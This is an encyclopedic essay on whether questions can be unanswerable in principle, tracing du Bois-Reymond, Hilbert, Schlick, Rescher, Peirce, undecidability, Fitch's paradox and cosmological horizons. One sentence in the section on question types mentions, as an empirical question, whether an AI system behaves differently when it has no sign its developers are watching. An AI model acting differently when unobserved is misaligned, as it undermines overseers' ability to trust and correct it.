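# Recognizing that a question is unanswerable in principle

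## What makes a question open, settled or unanswerable

A question is open if nobody has answered it or shown that it cannot be answered. Some of today's open questions will be answered, and others may stay open forever. Philosophers, mathematicians and scientists have long disagreed about whether anyone can tell in advance which ones will be answered. Much of this disagreement arises because they use words such as "unanswerable" and "in principle" in different senses. The disagreement matters to people who have to decide how much effort a hard problem deserves.

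### Du Bois-Reymond and Hilbert

The modern dispute goes back to Emil du Bois-Reymond's *Ignoramus et ignorabimus* (1872), an address in which the German physiologist argued that natural science could never explain consciousness or the nature of matter and force. To make the case about consciousness, he imagined that scientists had "astronomical knowledge" of a brain, meaning that they could calculate the position and motion of every particle in it, past or future, as they do for the planets. The same knowledge of a muscle or gland would explain everything it does. In a brain it would reveal only matter in motion, and he thought it inconceivable that any movement of particles could explain why someone feels pain or tastes something sweet. He expressly rejected the reply that science might manage it in a few thousand years. He wrote that scientists can say "ignoramus" (we do not know) about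 ordinary puzzles of the physical world and still hope to solve them, but must say "ignorabimus" (we will not know) about the nature of matter and force.

In *Mathematical Problems*, a lecture given in Paris in 1900, the German mathematician David Hilbert claimed that it must be possible to settle every definite mathematical problem exactly, either by answering the question as asked or by proving that no solution is possible. One of his examples was squaring the circle. Geometers had tried since antiquity to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compasses, until a proof showed that this was impossible. Hilbert counted the proof as a full solution, "although in another sense than that originally intended".

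Hilbert thought other sciences might work the same way, and pointed to perpetual motion. After inventors had failed to build a perpetual motion machine, physicists asked what must be true of the forces of nature if no such machine can exist, and this led them to the conservation of energy. Du Bois-Reymond had used the same example to opposite effect, calling mental phenomena as unintelligible as a *perpetuum mobile*. By Hilbert's standard, a sound proof that they were unintelligible would have settled the question of how mechanics explains the mind. The two men therefore disagreed less than their slogans suggest, but du Bois-Reymond relied on what he found inconceivable instead of a proof that others could check.

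Hilbert admitted that he had no proof either, and described his claim as a conviction that mathematicians shared. In 1930 he extended it to natural science, saying that there was no ignorabimus there either (translated by Smith (2004) in *Hilbert's 1930 Radio Address*). One day earlier, in the same city, the logician Kurt Gödel had announced that any consistent axiom system of the sort Hilbert wanted leaves some truths of arithmetic unprovable. Thomas Glasman (2026), in *Historical Notes*, takes this as a refutation of Hilbert's claim. Reichenberger (2019), in *From Solvability to Formal Decidability*, is more favorable to Hilbert, arguing that Gödel's theorems are themselves impossibility proofs, a type of solution that Hilbert had allowed for.

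It is useful to follow Hilbert and call a question settled once someone has answered it or shown that no answer is obtainable. Until then it is open. A question is permanently open if no inquirer will ever settle it, whether or not anyone knows this. Being permanently open is therefore different from being unanswerable. Nobody can square the circle with ruler and compasses, yet that problem is settled because the impossibility has been proved. Anyone could have found out whether a certain tree had an odd number of leaves this morning by counting them, but if nobody did, the question will most likely stay open forever.

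### What "in principle" leaves unsaid

People who call a question unanswerable usually add "in principle", which should mean that no inquiry of a specified kind could answer the question, however much time and effort it took. Often they don't specify the kind, and then the claim has no definite meaning.

Whether a question is answerable can depend on who is asking. Rescher (2009), in *The Reach of Ignorance*, mentions the question of what Julius Caesar had for breakfast on the Ides of March in 44 BC, the day he was murdered. Caesar or whoever served him could have answered it. A historian who has only the surviving books cannot answer it if none of them records the meal, however long she studies them.

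Whether a question can be answered also depends on the means of investigation. Nobody wrote down the last meals of the man whose frozen body came out of the Alpine ice in 1991, more than 5,000 years after his death. But *Seventy-five mosses and liverworts found frozen with the late Neolithic Tyrolean Iceman* reports that he died with ibex and red deer meat in his gut. Someone limited to written records would have had to call the question hopeless. Caesar's mourners burned his body, so his gut can't be examined, but a letter that mentions the breakfast might still turn up.

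Rescher treats what Caesar ate for breakfast as merely unknown, not inherently unknowable. But in the same chapter he lists the erasure of traces among the sources of ignorance that are inevitable given how nature works. When someone burns a page and scatters the ashes, for example, the writing is gone. Whether the question about Caesar's breakfast is unanswerable or merely unanswered therefore depends on whether a trace of the meal survives somewhere. Nobody knows whether one does, and it can't be determined from the wording of the question.

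Some writers hold the laws of nature fixed when judging whether a question is answerable in principle, and others do not. Moritz Schlick led the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers who tied the meaning of a statement to the ways of checking it. In *Unanswerable Questions* (1935), he asked what Plato was doing at eight in the morning on his fiftieth birthday. He agreed that people will never know, but called this an empirical impossibility, since it was only by chance that no notes survived. He held that the impossibility is still only empirical when a law of nature prevents an answer, provided one can say how the law would have to differ for the question to become answerable. On that reading, the question of what Caesar ate for breakfast is answerable in principle even if every trace has vanished, because one can describe a world in which an observer goes back and looks.

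Schlick concluded that no genuine question is unanswerable in principle. He argued that to explain what a question means is to describe how one would find its answer, so words for which nobody can describe such a method are not a question. He gave "What is the nature of time?" as an example of words that do not form a question until somebody explains them. His conclusion depends on this theory of meaning. Someone who thinks it is clear what it means to ask why the brain produces pain, but has no idea how one would find out, has a reason to doubt the theory.

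Logicians often use "possible in principle" to mean logically possible. Peluce (2020), in *On Martin-Löf's Constructive Optimism*, quotes Per Martin-Löf, who contrasts this with practical possibility, "which takes resources and so on into account". A proof too long for anyone to write out is still logically possible, because limits on time, memory and paper are ignored and only the rules of inference matter. Peluce objects that the chosen rules may not capture everything that is possible, and cites Henri Poincaré's remark that mathematicians have repeatedly widened what they mean by a solution.

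Du Bois-Reymond's claim also specifies a kind of inquiry, though readers easily miss it. Kügler, in *On the Pragmatics of Unanswerable Questions*, reads du Bois-Reymond's riddles as insoluble in the sense that nobody can explain the facts by the combinations and movements of parts of matter. To conclude that the riddles can never be solved, du Bois-Reymond needed a further premise, that knowledge of moving particles is the most complete knowledge of a material system anyone can expect to have. A critic can accept his whole argument about the brain and still reject that premise.

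### Knowing that some questions stay open, and knowing which

People in antiquity ate many billions of breakfasts, and historians will reconstruct very few of them. Most questions of the form "what did this person eat on that morning?" will therefore almost certainly stay open forever. We cannot tell from this which ones will, because a papyrus or a frozen body might still come to light for any given person and day. Someone who bet that a particular breakfast would stay unknown would nearly always win, but they would be relying on the general rate rather than on anything specific to that breakfast.

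Rescher puts the difference in logical notation, where K means "someone knows that" and F is some property. K(∃y)F(y) means that someone knows that something has the property, while (∃y)K F(y) means that there is a particular thing that someone knows has the property. For example, everyone may know that there are people in the Library of Congress at the moment without knowing who they are. Rescher's best case concerns safety measures. Statistics can establish that a speed limit saves lives, but nobody can identify a particular person who would otherwise have died.

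Rescher draws the stronger conclusion about facts that nobody can give an example of one that nobody knows, because presenting something as a fact means claiming to know it. This argument does not apply to questions. Anyone can write down the question about Caesar's breakfast without knowing the answer, as Rescher allows, so logic does not rule out identifying a question that will stay open. Doing so would require evidence about that particular question, which counting questions does not provide. Peluce reports that the logician Solomon Feferman was similarly cautious about mathematics: there may be absolutely unsolvable problems "out there" even if nobody can produce one and show that it is unsolvable.

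### Single questions and problem families

An algorithm is a procedure that a computer can carry out step by step, without guesswork. A formal system consists of fixed axioms and rules of inference, under which a computer can check whether something is a proof. Hilbert asked for much the same thing in 1900. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to The Church-Turing Thesis* quotes a passage in which he accepts a statement in a science as correct only if it follows from the axioms in a finite number of logical steps.

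*Undecidable problems* (Poonen, 2012) distinguishes two senses in which mathematicians use "undecidable". In one sense, a single statement is undecidable if neither it nor its negation is provable in a given formal system. "Independent" is the clearer word for this. The continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinite size lies strictly between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers, is independent of ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, if those axioms are consistent. Independence is always relative to a particular system, and a different system may prove the statement.

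In its other sense, "undecidable" applies to a problem family, an infinite set of yes-or-no questions of the same form. A family is undecidable if no algorithm correctly answers every question in it. Poonen's example is the family of questions about whether a given polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in integers. No algorithm can answer all of these questions, though many are easy. For example, x² + y² = 25 has the solution x = 3, y = 4.

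A single yes-or-no question can never be undecidable in this sense. If one program prints "yes" whatever the input and another prints "no", one of them is a correct algorithm for the question. The definition requires only that a correct algorithm exist, so it doesn't matter whether anyone knows which program is correct. *Projected Entangled Pair States* (2018) extends the argument to any finite number of questions. Ten questions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists of answers, so if 1,024 programs each print a different list, one of them prints the correct list.

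So decidability in this technical sense guarantees much less than it seems to. *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable* (2026) gives a more serious example, a yes-or-no property of quantum systems built from many small parts, each with a state space of size *d*. For every fixed *d*, there is a program that correctly decides whether a system has the property. But no single program works for all values of *d*, so there is no mechanical way to find the right program for a given *d*.

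An individual unsolved problem can't be undecidable or intractable in the sense that a family of problems can. A person who suspects that a famous conjecture is undecidable can only mean that it is independent of a formal system, and should say which one. A problem family is intractable if a known procedure solves it but needs time or memory that grows too fast for large instances. A single instance has no growth rate. It may take a great deal of computation to solve, but only because of its size and the available methods.

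It is also possible to prove that undecidable families of questions exist without identifying one. *Are problems in Quantum Information Theory (un)decidable?* (2011) gives the standard counting argument. Every algorithm has a finite description, so all algorithms can be put in a numbered list. If the questions in a family are numbered too, the family corresponds to the set of numbers whose questions have the answer yes, and no numbered list can contain all such sets. There are therefore more families than algorithms, so some families are undecidable. Alan Turing separately proved that a particular family is undecidable, the one that asks of each computer program whether it ever stops.

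### Mathematical, empirical and conceptual questions

How a question could be settled depends on its type, and research on artificial intelligence (AI) raises several types of question at once. An AI system is aligned if it tries to do what the people it serves want. "Alignment" refers to both this property and the research that aims to achieve it.

Whether there are infinitely many prime numbers of the form 2ⁿ + 1 is a mathematical question that Hilbert mentioned in 1900 as looking quite unapproachable. A proof either way would answer it, and mathematicians largely agree on what a proof is.

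An empirical question is one that observation and experiment must answer, such as whether a particular AI system behaves the same way when it has no sign that its developers are watching. People may be unable to get the observations they need, as with the question of what Caesar ate for breakfast, but they know what kind of observation is missing.

If a person wishes for one thing today but would wish for another after thinking it over, what she wants is a conceptual question. More data about her will not help until people agree on which wish counts. Kügler's analysis fits this case because he argues that whether a reply is a complete answer depends partly on what the questioner will accept. His main example is the question of why the world exists. Thomas Aquinas answered that God caused it, and held that people can speak of God only by analogy. Ludwig Wittgenstein refused to count an analogy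 as an answer if nobody could restate it in plain factual terms, so he did not accept the theological reply.

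## The argument that nothing marks an open question as permanently open

Statistics about lost breakfasts show that some questions will stay open, but they do not single one out. A long-standing line of argument in philosophy holds that nothing else will single one out either, short of settling the question. One can set it out in three premises:

1. To know that an open question will stay open forever, a person must know that no future method, concept or piece of evidence will settle it.
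2. Nobody can read this off the question, or off the record of failed attempts to answer it.
3. Until something settles them, an answerable question and a permanently open one can look the same.

The conclusion is that only an answer or an impossibility proof can show whether a question is answerable. An impossibility proof shows that nobody can solve a problem by specified means, for example that nobody can square the circle with a compass and straightedge.

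Raleigh (2023), in *What can we know about unanswerable questions?*, discusses a closely related argument and names it after two American philosophers, Charles Sanders Peirce and Nicholas Rescher. The Peirce-Rescher thesis is that nobody can know for sure that a particular unsolved scientific question will remain unsolved forever. Raleigh applies it only to yes-or-no questions about empirical matters, leaving out mathematics and morals. The thesis concerns every actual knower of any species, anywhere in the universe and at any time. If astronomers learned that a meteor would destroy all life on Earth next week, they would know that humans will never answer many questions, but not that those questions will remain unsolved forever, because inquirers on other planets might still answer them.

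The thesis allows that many questions will in fact stay open. Rescher gives a reason to think that ignorance will never run out, namely that every answer raises new questions. Van Woudenberg's review *Ignorance*, of Rescher's book of the same name, points out that although there will always be questions nobody has answered yet, each of them may be answerable.

### Concepts that nobody has yet

Rescher supports premise 2 mainly by arguing that future scientists will use concepts that nobody can form today. In *The Reach of Ignorance* he remarks that Caesar could not have known that his sword contained tungsten. Caesar was clever enough, but no Roman had the concept of tungsten. Raleigh quotes a similar example from Rescher, that Aristotle could not have thought about quantum electrodynamics, the modern theory of how light interacts with charged particles. People today are in the same position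 with the science of the far future, since they can only imagine it using the concepts they already have.

Rescher infers from this that we cannot predict in detail what future science will not accomplish, just as we cannot predict what it will. Poznanski quotes a related 1999 statement by Rescher that no general principles give us reason to think any issue in natural science lies beyond its powers.

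The inference from "will" to "will not" is weaker than it looks, because we can sometimes rule out an outcome without being able to predict what will happen. Someone watching a chess game may have no idea what a grandmaster will play next, but can be certain that a bishop that starts on a white square will never stand on a black one, because the rules prevent it however inventive the players are. Physicists similarly use the laws of nature to rule out perpetual motion machines, without trying to foresee what inventors will think of. Rescher could fairly reply that scientists sometimes revise what they take to be laws of nature, whereas the rules of chess are fixed. But his conclusion would then depend on how well established a given law is, and not only on the difficulty of foreseeing new ideas.

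Rescher's point also applies better to some questions than to others. In *The problem of future knowledge*, Rescher (2012) argues that much of what people will know in the future is inscrutable today, but he makes an exception for facts about the past. To find out what Caesar ate, historians need a surviving trace of the meal, and if none survives, new concepts or theories will not supply one.

The argument is strongest for questions such as why brain activity comes with feelings, where people do not know what sort of concept an answer would use. Even there, it gives a reason not to declare the question hopeless, but no reason to expect that anyone will ever find the right concept.

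Premise 2 also covers the record of failed attempts. A failure shows that a method did not work, and later success often comes from research with a different aim. Rescher's example is Louis Pasteur, who was studying chicken cholera when he happened to inject some hens with a weakened culture. They fell ill and recovered, and later survived a fresh culture strong enough to kill an ordinary hen. This led Pasteur to a way of making vaccines. A list of every deliberate attempt to prevent the disease would have contained no hint of it.

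### Comte, Legendre and Rutherford

In an 1887 essay about life after death, Peirce argued from history that it is folly to say something can never be found out. He said that people might one day find out whether there is life after death. Raleigh quotes his two examples.

One was the French philosopher Auguste Comte, who had said that nobody could ever learn the chemical composition of the stars. His claim stood for at least 24 years, although Peirce wrote that someone made the discovery "before his book had reached its readers". Comte made the claim in the second volume of his *Cours de philosophie positive*, published in 1835. In 1859 and 1860, after Comte had died, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen worked out how to identify chemical elements from the lines in a spectrum. William Huggins and William Allen Miller published their analysis of the light of several bright stars in 1864.

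The real chronology is more useful than Peirce's version because it shows where Comte went wrong. He reasoned that astronomers can only look at the stars, and that looking would never reveal what they are made of. But Joseph von Fraunhofer had already published a map of the dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight in 1817, and he had seen lines in starlight too. So when Comte wrote, scientists had the relevant kind of observation, but they did not yet know that the dark lines in a star's spectrum match the bright lines that particular elements give off when heated. Comte was right that astronomers had only light to work with, but he underestimated how much they could learn from it. This fits Rescher's account fairly well.

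Peirce was still complaining about Comte two decades later. In the manuscript *a neglected argument fragments* (1908), he described Comte as the chief of a tribe of oracles who close roads of inquiry.

Peirce's other example is much shakier. He wrote that the French mathematician Adrien-Marie Legendre had thought a theorem about numbers was probably beyond the power of the human mind to prove, and that the next writer on the subject gave six proofs. Peirce did not name the theorem, but he may have meant the law of quadratic reciprocity, since Carl Friedrich Gauss published six proofs of it between 1801 and 1818. For two prime numbers, the law relates whether each leaves the same remainder as some square when divided by the other. But Legendre had published an attempted proof in 1785 and thought he had a complete one in 1798, so he can hardly have considered the law unprovable. Either Peirce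 meant some other theorem or he misremembered, and the story should not count as evidence until somebody finds the passage in Legendre.

Raleigh adds a third case, taken from Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, read this in a newspaper the next day, went for a walk, and thought of a chain reaction in which neutrons from one atom would set off the next. Russell says the problem went from impossible to essentially solved in less than 24 hours.

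That overstates what Szilard had. In 1933 he knew of no element that would sustain such a reaction. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann did not find the evidence that uranium splits until December 1938, and the first reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942. The case also differs from Comte's because Comte said that a question had no obtainable answer, whereas Rutherford wrongly answered the question of whether atoms can supply useful power. His mistake shows that a leading expert can misjudge what is possible, but it is not an example of someone answering a supposedly unanswerable question.

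Of the three stories, only Comte's clearly illustrates what Peirce meant. In another passage that Raleigh quotes, Charles Darwin wrote in 1871 that it is people who know little who insist science will never solve some problem. Rutherford's mistake suggests that expertise does little to prevent such errors.

### Why the famous mistakes prove little

Raleigh says that such examples are hardly decisive by themselves. One reason is that if someone wrongly calls a question unanswerable, an answer may eventually expose the mistake, but if they are right, the question stays open and nobody can ever report that the prediction has come true.

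Suppose that over two centuries experts declared 100 questions unanswerable and were right about 95 of them. Once people have answered the other five, a historian who collects the cases with a known outcome will find five mistakes and no successes. If the experts had been right about only 20, she would find up to 80 mistakes and still no successes. Her cases would all be mistakes either way, so she cannot tell from them how reliable the experts were. She would need a list of every claim they made, including the forgotten ones, and even then the share that later work had refuted would only be a minimum for their error rate.

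Predictions written down before the outcome was known are better evidence. In 1935, Schlick listed three questions that he thought people would obviously never answer. One was about Plato's fiftieth birthday, another was how much Homer weighed when he wrote the first line of the *Iliad*, and the third was whether a three-inch, fish-shaped piece of silver lies on the far side of the Moon. He said that nobody would ever travel round the Moon to look, though he did not think the trip impossible in principle.

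A Soviet probe photographed the far side of the Moon in 1959, and three American astronauts flew round the Moon in 1968, so Schlick's reason for one of his three predictions failed within a lifetime. All three predictions have still held up so far. Nobody has searched the far side closely enough to find an object three inches long, and nobody knows anything more about Homer's weight. Three questions are far too few to give an error rate, but the Moon question shows that a question can stay unanswered after someone's reason for calling it unanswerable has been refuted.

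Mathematicians have sometimes confirmed predictions that a problem could not be solved. In 1775 the Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would no longer examine attempts to square the circle, trisect an angle or double a cube, or designs for perpetual motion machines. It had no proof that the three geometrical problems were insoluble with ruler and compasses. Pierre Wantzel proved this for trisecting an angle and doubling a cube in 1837, and Ferdinand von Lindemann proved it for squaring the circle in 1882. The Academy's correct prediction is as relevant as Comte's mistaken one to judging claims of this kind. The selection effect distorts the record most where impossibility proofs are scarce, as they are for most empirical questions.

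### How sure a person has to be

The force of the argument depends heavily on how strictly one takes the word "know" in Premise 1. If knowing requires absolute certainty, the premise is true but proves too much. In *Fallibilism, Continuity, and Evolution*, Peirce argued that nobody can be absolutely certain of any matter of fact, because all such reasoning extends what people have found in a sample to unexamined cases, which may be different. He applied this to the sun's rising tomorrow. By that standard, nobody knows that a question will stay open or that the library will open on Monday, so the argument would reveal nothing special about open questions.

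Peirce did not think this left people helpless. He said no one should offer odds longer than about a million million to one on any truth of science, and he expected listeners to object that many things are "substantially certain" for practical purposes. If that practical standard is applied to open questions, premise 1 becomes weaker and requires only good evidence that future inquirers are very unlikely to settle the question. People sometimes have such evidence. For example, it would be foolish to bet that anyone will ever learn Homer's weight at the moment Schlick asked about.

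Evidence about the world makes this bet foolish, not the wording of the question. "How much did he weigh when he started?" is easy to answer about a boxer whom officials weighed before a fight. People are confident about Homer because they know that bodies decay and that no record of his weight has come down to them. Premise 2 allows them to use this evidence, since it only concerns what one can learn from the question and the record of failed attempts to answer it.

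How hard it is to satisfy premise 1 also depends on which inquirers it covers. Van Woudenberg distinguishes what beings like us can't know from what no being could know. People can't predict how a tossed coin will land, but a mind that knew all the forces acting on it might be able to. Showing that humans will never answer a question requires facts about human abilities and the instruments humans could build. Raleigh's version covers every knower in the universe, so satisfying it would also require facts about minds of which nobody has any experience.

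Premise 3 leaves room for probabilities too. It says that answerable and permanently open questions *can* look the same, not that they look the same equally often. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, shows why this matters. If F is some feature of a question, such as a long series of failures by able people, then

odds that the question is permanently open, given F = earlier odds × (probability of F if it is permanently open ÷ probability of F if it is not).

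Suppose someone starts with a 10 percent probability that a question is permanently open, which is odds of 1 to 9. If F is three times as common among permanently open questions as among others, learning that the question has F raises her odds to 1 to 3, or 25 percent. To become 95 percent sure, she would need a feature 171 times as common among permanently open questions. A feature may therefore be real evidence that a question will stay open and still fall far short of showing that it will.

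It is harder to find out how large the ratio is. Nobody has a sample of questions known to be permanently open, so nobody can count how often F occurs among them. Problems that mathematicians have proved insoluble could serve as a substitute, but those are the ones whose insolubility they were able to prove, and they may not resemble the rest. Estimates based on how long a problem has been open don't need such a sample, but they require other assumptions.

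### Whether the conclusion says anything

A critic may suspect that the argument's conclusion is true only by definition. The conclusion is that only an answer or an impossibility proof distinguishes answerable questions from unanswerable ones. If somebody found another way to show that a question has no obtainable answer, a defender could call that an impossibility proof too, so no discovery would ever count against the conclusion.

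If "impossibility proof" has its narrower mathematical meaning, the conclusion is substantive but probably false. Imagine that a dying woman seals a letter without telling anyone what is in it, and after her death her executor burns it unread and scatters the ashes. The executor has excellent evidence that nobody will ever learn what she wrote, though he has not proved a theorem and did not get his evidence from the wording of the question.

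Rescher claimed that nobody can identify a particular event that no one ever mentions. Van Woudenberg replied that while hiking in the Yukon he once saw a hare jump into the water, and that no one else saw it. If he had never mentioned it, he would have known of such an event. Like the executor, he could have known something about what people would never say or learn because he controlled the evidence.

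The useful version of the argument is narrower. It concerns internal marks, which are features that someone can read off a question's wording, form or record of failed attempts without settling the question. The claim is that no internal mark gives good reason to believe that an open question will stay open however long people work on it. This is not true by definition, since somebody might find a mark that does. The burned letter is not a counterexample, because the executor relies on what he did with the letter and not on any feature of the question.

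Regular polygons give the claim some support. Ancient geometers could construct regular polygons with 3, 4, 5 and 15 sides using only a ruler and compasses, but not ones with 7 or 17. For about two thousand years the two unsolved problems looked alike, with the same wording except for the number and the same record of failure. In 1796 Gauss discovered that the 17-sided figure is constructible, and in 1837 Wantzel proved that the 7-sided one is not. Nobody can give an example in which one of the two questions is known to be permanently open, so a pair like this, in which both questions were eventually settled, is the nearest thing to direct evidence for premise 3.

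Since then, however, anyone has been able to tell whether a regular polygon is constructible by factoring its number of sides. The number was always part of the question's wording, but nobody could use it as a mark until mathematicians proved a theorem about all regular polygons. So people may be able to recognize an unanswerable question by its form if somebody has already proved something general about questions of that form. A defender of the argument can say that the theorem has settled every question it covers, including those nobody has yet asked. That is reasonable, but a defender who says this concedes that people need not study each question separately.

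### What a counterexample would have to look like

Refuting the claim about internal marks requires a feature that people can recognize while the question is still open, such as a form of words that defeats every possible answer. Raleigh looks for limits of this kind by applying the Peirce-Rescher thesis to itself. Anyone who proposes a wording like this would have to show that it still expresses a genuine question, because Schlick would say that it expresses none.

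A statistical regularity would also count as a mark, if questions with some feature stayed open forever far more often than otherwise similar questions. The proposer would have to explain how anyone measured that rate, since nothing about an open question shows that it will stay open.

A physical law that put some evidence out of reach would, if the law were secure, refute the conclusion that only an answer or a mathematical proof can show whether a question can be answered. It would not refute the weaker claim that nothing in the question itself marks it as permanently open, because people learn physical laws by studying nature, not by reading the question.

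Any proposed mark should also pass a historical test: apply it to questions that were open in, say, 1835, and see which ones it would have classed as unanswerable. "Astronomers can only look at it" would have included the chemistry of the stars, which was later discovered. In 1795, a test based on long failure by able people would have ruled out constructing the 17-sided polygon as well as the 7-sided one, though only the 7-sided one is impossible with straightedge and compass. A mark that picked out the 7-sided polygon but not the 17-sided one, without help from the theorem, would be a serious counterexample.

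## Questions whose unanswerability can be read from their form or from physical law

Logicians have come close to wording a question so that no possible answer is correct, and the laws of physics seem to make some other questions unanswerable however they are worded.

### Truths that nobody can know

It may well be true that a particular tree, in full leaf this morning, had an odd number of leaves and that nobody ever knows it did. But a short proof shows that nobody can ever know this whole statement to be true. If p stands for "the tree had an odd number of leaves this morning" and Kp for "someone at some time knows that p", the statement is "p and not Kp".

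1. Suppose that someone at some time knows "p and not Kp".
2. Whoever knows that two things are both true knows each of them. So this person knows p, which makes Kp true.
3. The person also knows "not Kp". People can only know what is true, so Kp is false.
4. Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other. So nobody ever knows "p and not Kp".

The proof uses only logic and the meaning of "know", so better instruments or cleverer inquirers would not help. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002), the American logician Frederic Fitch published it in 1963, after an anonymous referee had sent him the idea in 1945. Sixty years later, scholars identified the referee as Alonzo Church. The result is a problem for the view that every truth can be known. If every truth could be known, no truth could have the form "p and not Kp", so every truth would be known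 by someone at some time.

Philosophers disagree about whether the reasoning contains a mistake. Robert Nozick rejected step 2, but Timothy Williamson and Mark Jago found versions of the argument that don't need it. Williamson also suggested that people who think all truths are knowable could adopt intuitionistic logic, in which showing that a statement cannot be false does not prove it true. This blocks the conclusion that every truth is known by someone, but the four steps still hold. JC Beall's objection challenges the steps themselves, but it requires accepting that some contradictions about what people know are true.

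The proof shows that nobody can know that the answer to "Did the tree have an odd number of leaves, without anyone ever knowing that it did?" is yes, but it does not rule out knowing that the answer is no. Someone who counted the leaves this morning knows that it is no, whatever she found. An even number makes the first half of the statement false, and an odd number makes the second half false because she knows that the number was odd. The wording therefore does not show that the question will stay open.

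If the tree burned down at noon before anyone had counted, nobody will ever answer the question either way. But as with the burned letter, a witness knows this from the fire, not from the wording. The fire also makes the plain question of whether the number was odd unanswerable.

People sometimes do not know whether they know something. Fine (2017), in *Ignorance of ignorance*, proved that nobody can know they are in this state about a particular matter if anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. Without that disputed assumption, people can know they are in this state.

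The sentence "Nobody ever knows that this sentence is true" produces a contradiction, which is different from a clear question whose answer is out of reach. If someone knew the sentence was true, it would be true, and then nobody would know it. So nobody knows it. But this reasoning proves the sentence, so anyone who follows it seems to know that the sentence is true. Philosophers call this the paradox of the knower.

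Asking for an example works better. "What is an example of a truth that nobody ever knows?" has correct answers, as *The Reach of Ignorance* shows. If Ann does not know one fact and Bob does not know another, neither of them knows the two facts combined. Combining one such fact for every knower there will ever be gives a fact none of them knows. But nobody can know that a particular answer is correct, because that would mean knowing a statement of the form "p and not Kp". After the fire, either "the number was odd" or "the number was even" is a correct answer, but nobody can ever know which.

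### Whether science has insoluble questions

Rescher thought he had found an unanswerable question in science too. In *Epistemic Logic* (2005), he asked whether there are scientific questions that inquiry would never resolve even if it went on forever. He argued that nobody can settle this because nobody can foresee how science will change, and concluded that this question is itself one that inquiry would never resolve. Raleigh points out that Rescher contradicts himself by saying that nobody can identify an insoluble scientific question and then identifying one.

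Raleigh develops the contradiction into a proof about a question called QINS: is there a specific yes-or-no question about a matter of empirical fact that we will never solve? "We" means every actual knower, anywhere and at any time. To solve QINS with a yes, someone must know of a particular question that nobody will ever solve it. To solve it with a no, someone must know that people or other inquirers will eventually solve every empirical question. Neither seems likely, so it is natural to think that QINS itself is insoluble. Raleigh's first argument shows that nobody can know this:

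1. QINS is a genuine yes-or-no question about an empirical matter (premise).
2. Suppose we know that nobody will ever solve QINS.
3. Then nobody ever will, because what we know is true.
4. From 1 and 2, we know of a specific empirical question that nobody will ever solve it.
5. That is what it takes to answer QINS with a yes, so we have solved QINS.
6. Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other. So we will never know that nobody will ever solve QINS.

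QINS may still be insoluble. As with the uncounted leaves, something can be true even though nobody could know it without making it false.

The second argument concerns another question, QQINS: will we ever solve QINS? In slightly shortened form it runs:

1. QQINS is a genuine yes-or-no question about an empirical matter (premise).
2. We know from the first argument that nobody will ever know that QINS is insoluble. So nobody will ever be able to answer QQINS with a no.
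3. Suppose we also know that nobody will ever know that QINS is soluble. Then nobody will ever be able to answer QQINS with a yes either.
4. So we know of a specific empirical question, QQINS, that nobody will ever solve it.
5. That answers QINS with a yes, so we know that QINS is soluble.
6. This contradicts line 3. So we can never know that nobody will ever know that QINS is soluble.

Line 5 relies on the assumption that anyone who solves QINS will know that they have solved it. Philosophers dispute the general principle that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it, but Raleigh considers the assumption harmless here.

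Both arguments also depend on their first premise, that QINS is a genuine question. Scientists sometimes discover that a question was confused. If QINS were confused, we could know that nobody will ever answer it, but we would not have identified a genuine insoluble question, so there would be no contradiction. Raleigh thinks this is unlikely because QINS is only about questions, and scientists will probably not stop believing in them. That is reasonable but not certain, because the sentence behind the paradox of the knower also consists of ordinary words and, like QINS, is partly about itself.

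Raleigh requires a particular example before answering QINS with a yes, and only this high standard makes the question hard. On an ordinary reading, people can already answer yes, because there are far too many small facts for anyone to find them all out, as Raleigh agrees. Both conclusions are then true but trivial.

If one accepts that demand, nobody who knows that some empirical questions will never be solved can also know that the Peirce-Rescher thesis is true. According to the thesis, nobody can know of a particular unsolved scientific question that it will stay unsolved. If someone knew both things, she would know that nobody can ever solve QINS with a yes or a no. She would then know of a particular question that it will stay unsolved, which contradicts the thesis. The thesis may still be true, and there may be good evidence for it.

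### Evidence that is out of reach

Nothing travels faster than light, so an event can have left a trace here only if light from it could have arrived by now. Physicists call the region containing all such events our past light cone. Questions about events outside it are often unanswerable only for now. Nobody on Earth can know today whether a star 1,000 light years away exploded last year, but astronomers will be able to find out in 999 years.

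The barrier can become permanent if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, because light that distant galaxies emit after a certain time will then never get here. *Viaggiu holographic dark energy in light of DESI DR2* (2026) gives the standard definition of this boundary, the future event horizon, as the distance to the farthest event that an observer carried along by the expansion can ever observe:

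R(t) = a(t) × ∫ dt′/a(t′), with the integral running from t to infinity.

Here a(t) measures how much the universe has stretched by time t, and the units make the speed of light 1. If a(t) grows exponentially at a constant rate H, the integral is finite and the horizon is at a distance of 1/H. If a(t) grows as t^(2/3), as it would in a flat universe containing only matter, the integral is infinite, so there is no horizon and light from every event eventually arrives.

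Which of these applies depends on dark energy, the name for whatever is making the expansion accelerate. If its density stays constant, the horizon is now between 16 and 17 billion light years away. But *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025* (Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues, 2025) combined a large survey of galaxies with data on supernovae and on the radiation left over from the early universe, and found compelling evidence that dark energy is decaying. One model in the paper gave a 93.8 percent preference for a future in which the energy of empty space becomes negative, which may end with the universe collapsing. In that case, the distance to the horizon calculated from constant dark energy is wrong.

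According to Bamonti (2026), in *Does DESI Provide Evidence for Dynamical Dark Energy?*, a modified law of gravity can produce exactly the same expansion history as a changing form of dark energy. Observations that depend only on this history therefore cannot distinguish the two explanations, even in principle. This limit is proven only for that kind of evidence, and observations of how quickly galaxies cluster together might still distinguish them.

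A horizon also limits only observers on one side of it. If a star explodes beyond our horizon today, we will never see it, but any astronomers living near the star will. The horizon therefore does not refute the Peirce-Rescher thesis, which covers every knower in the universe.

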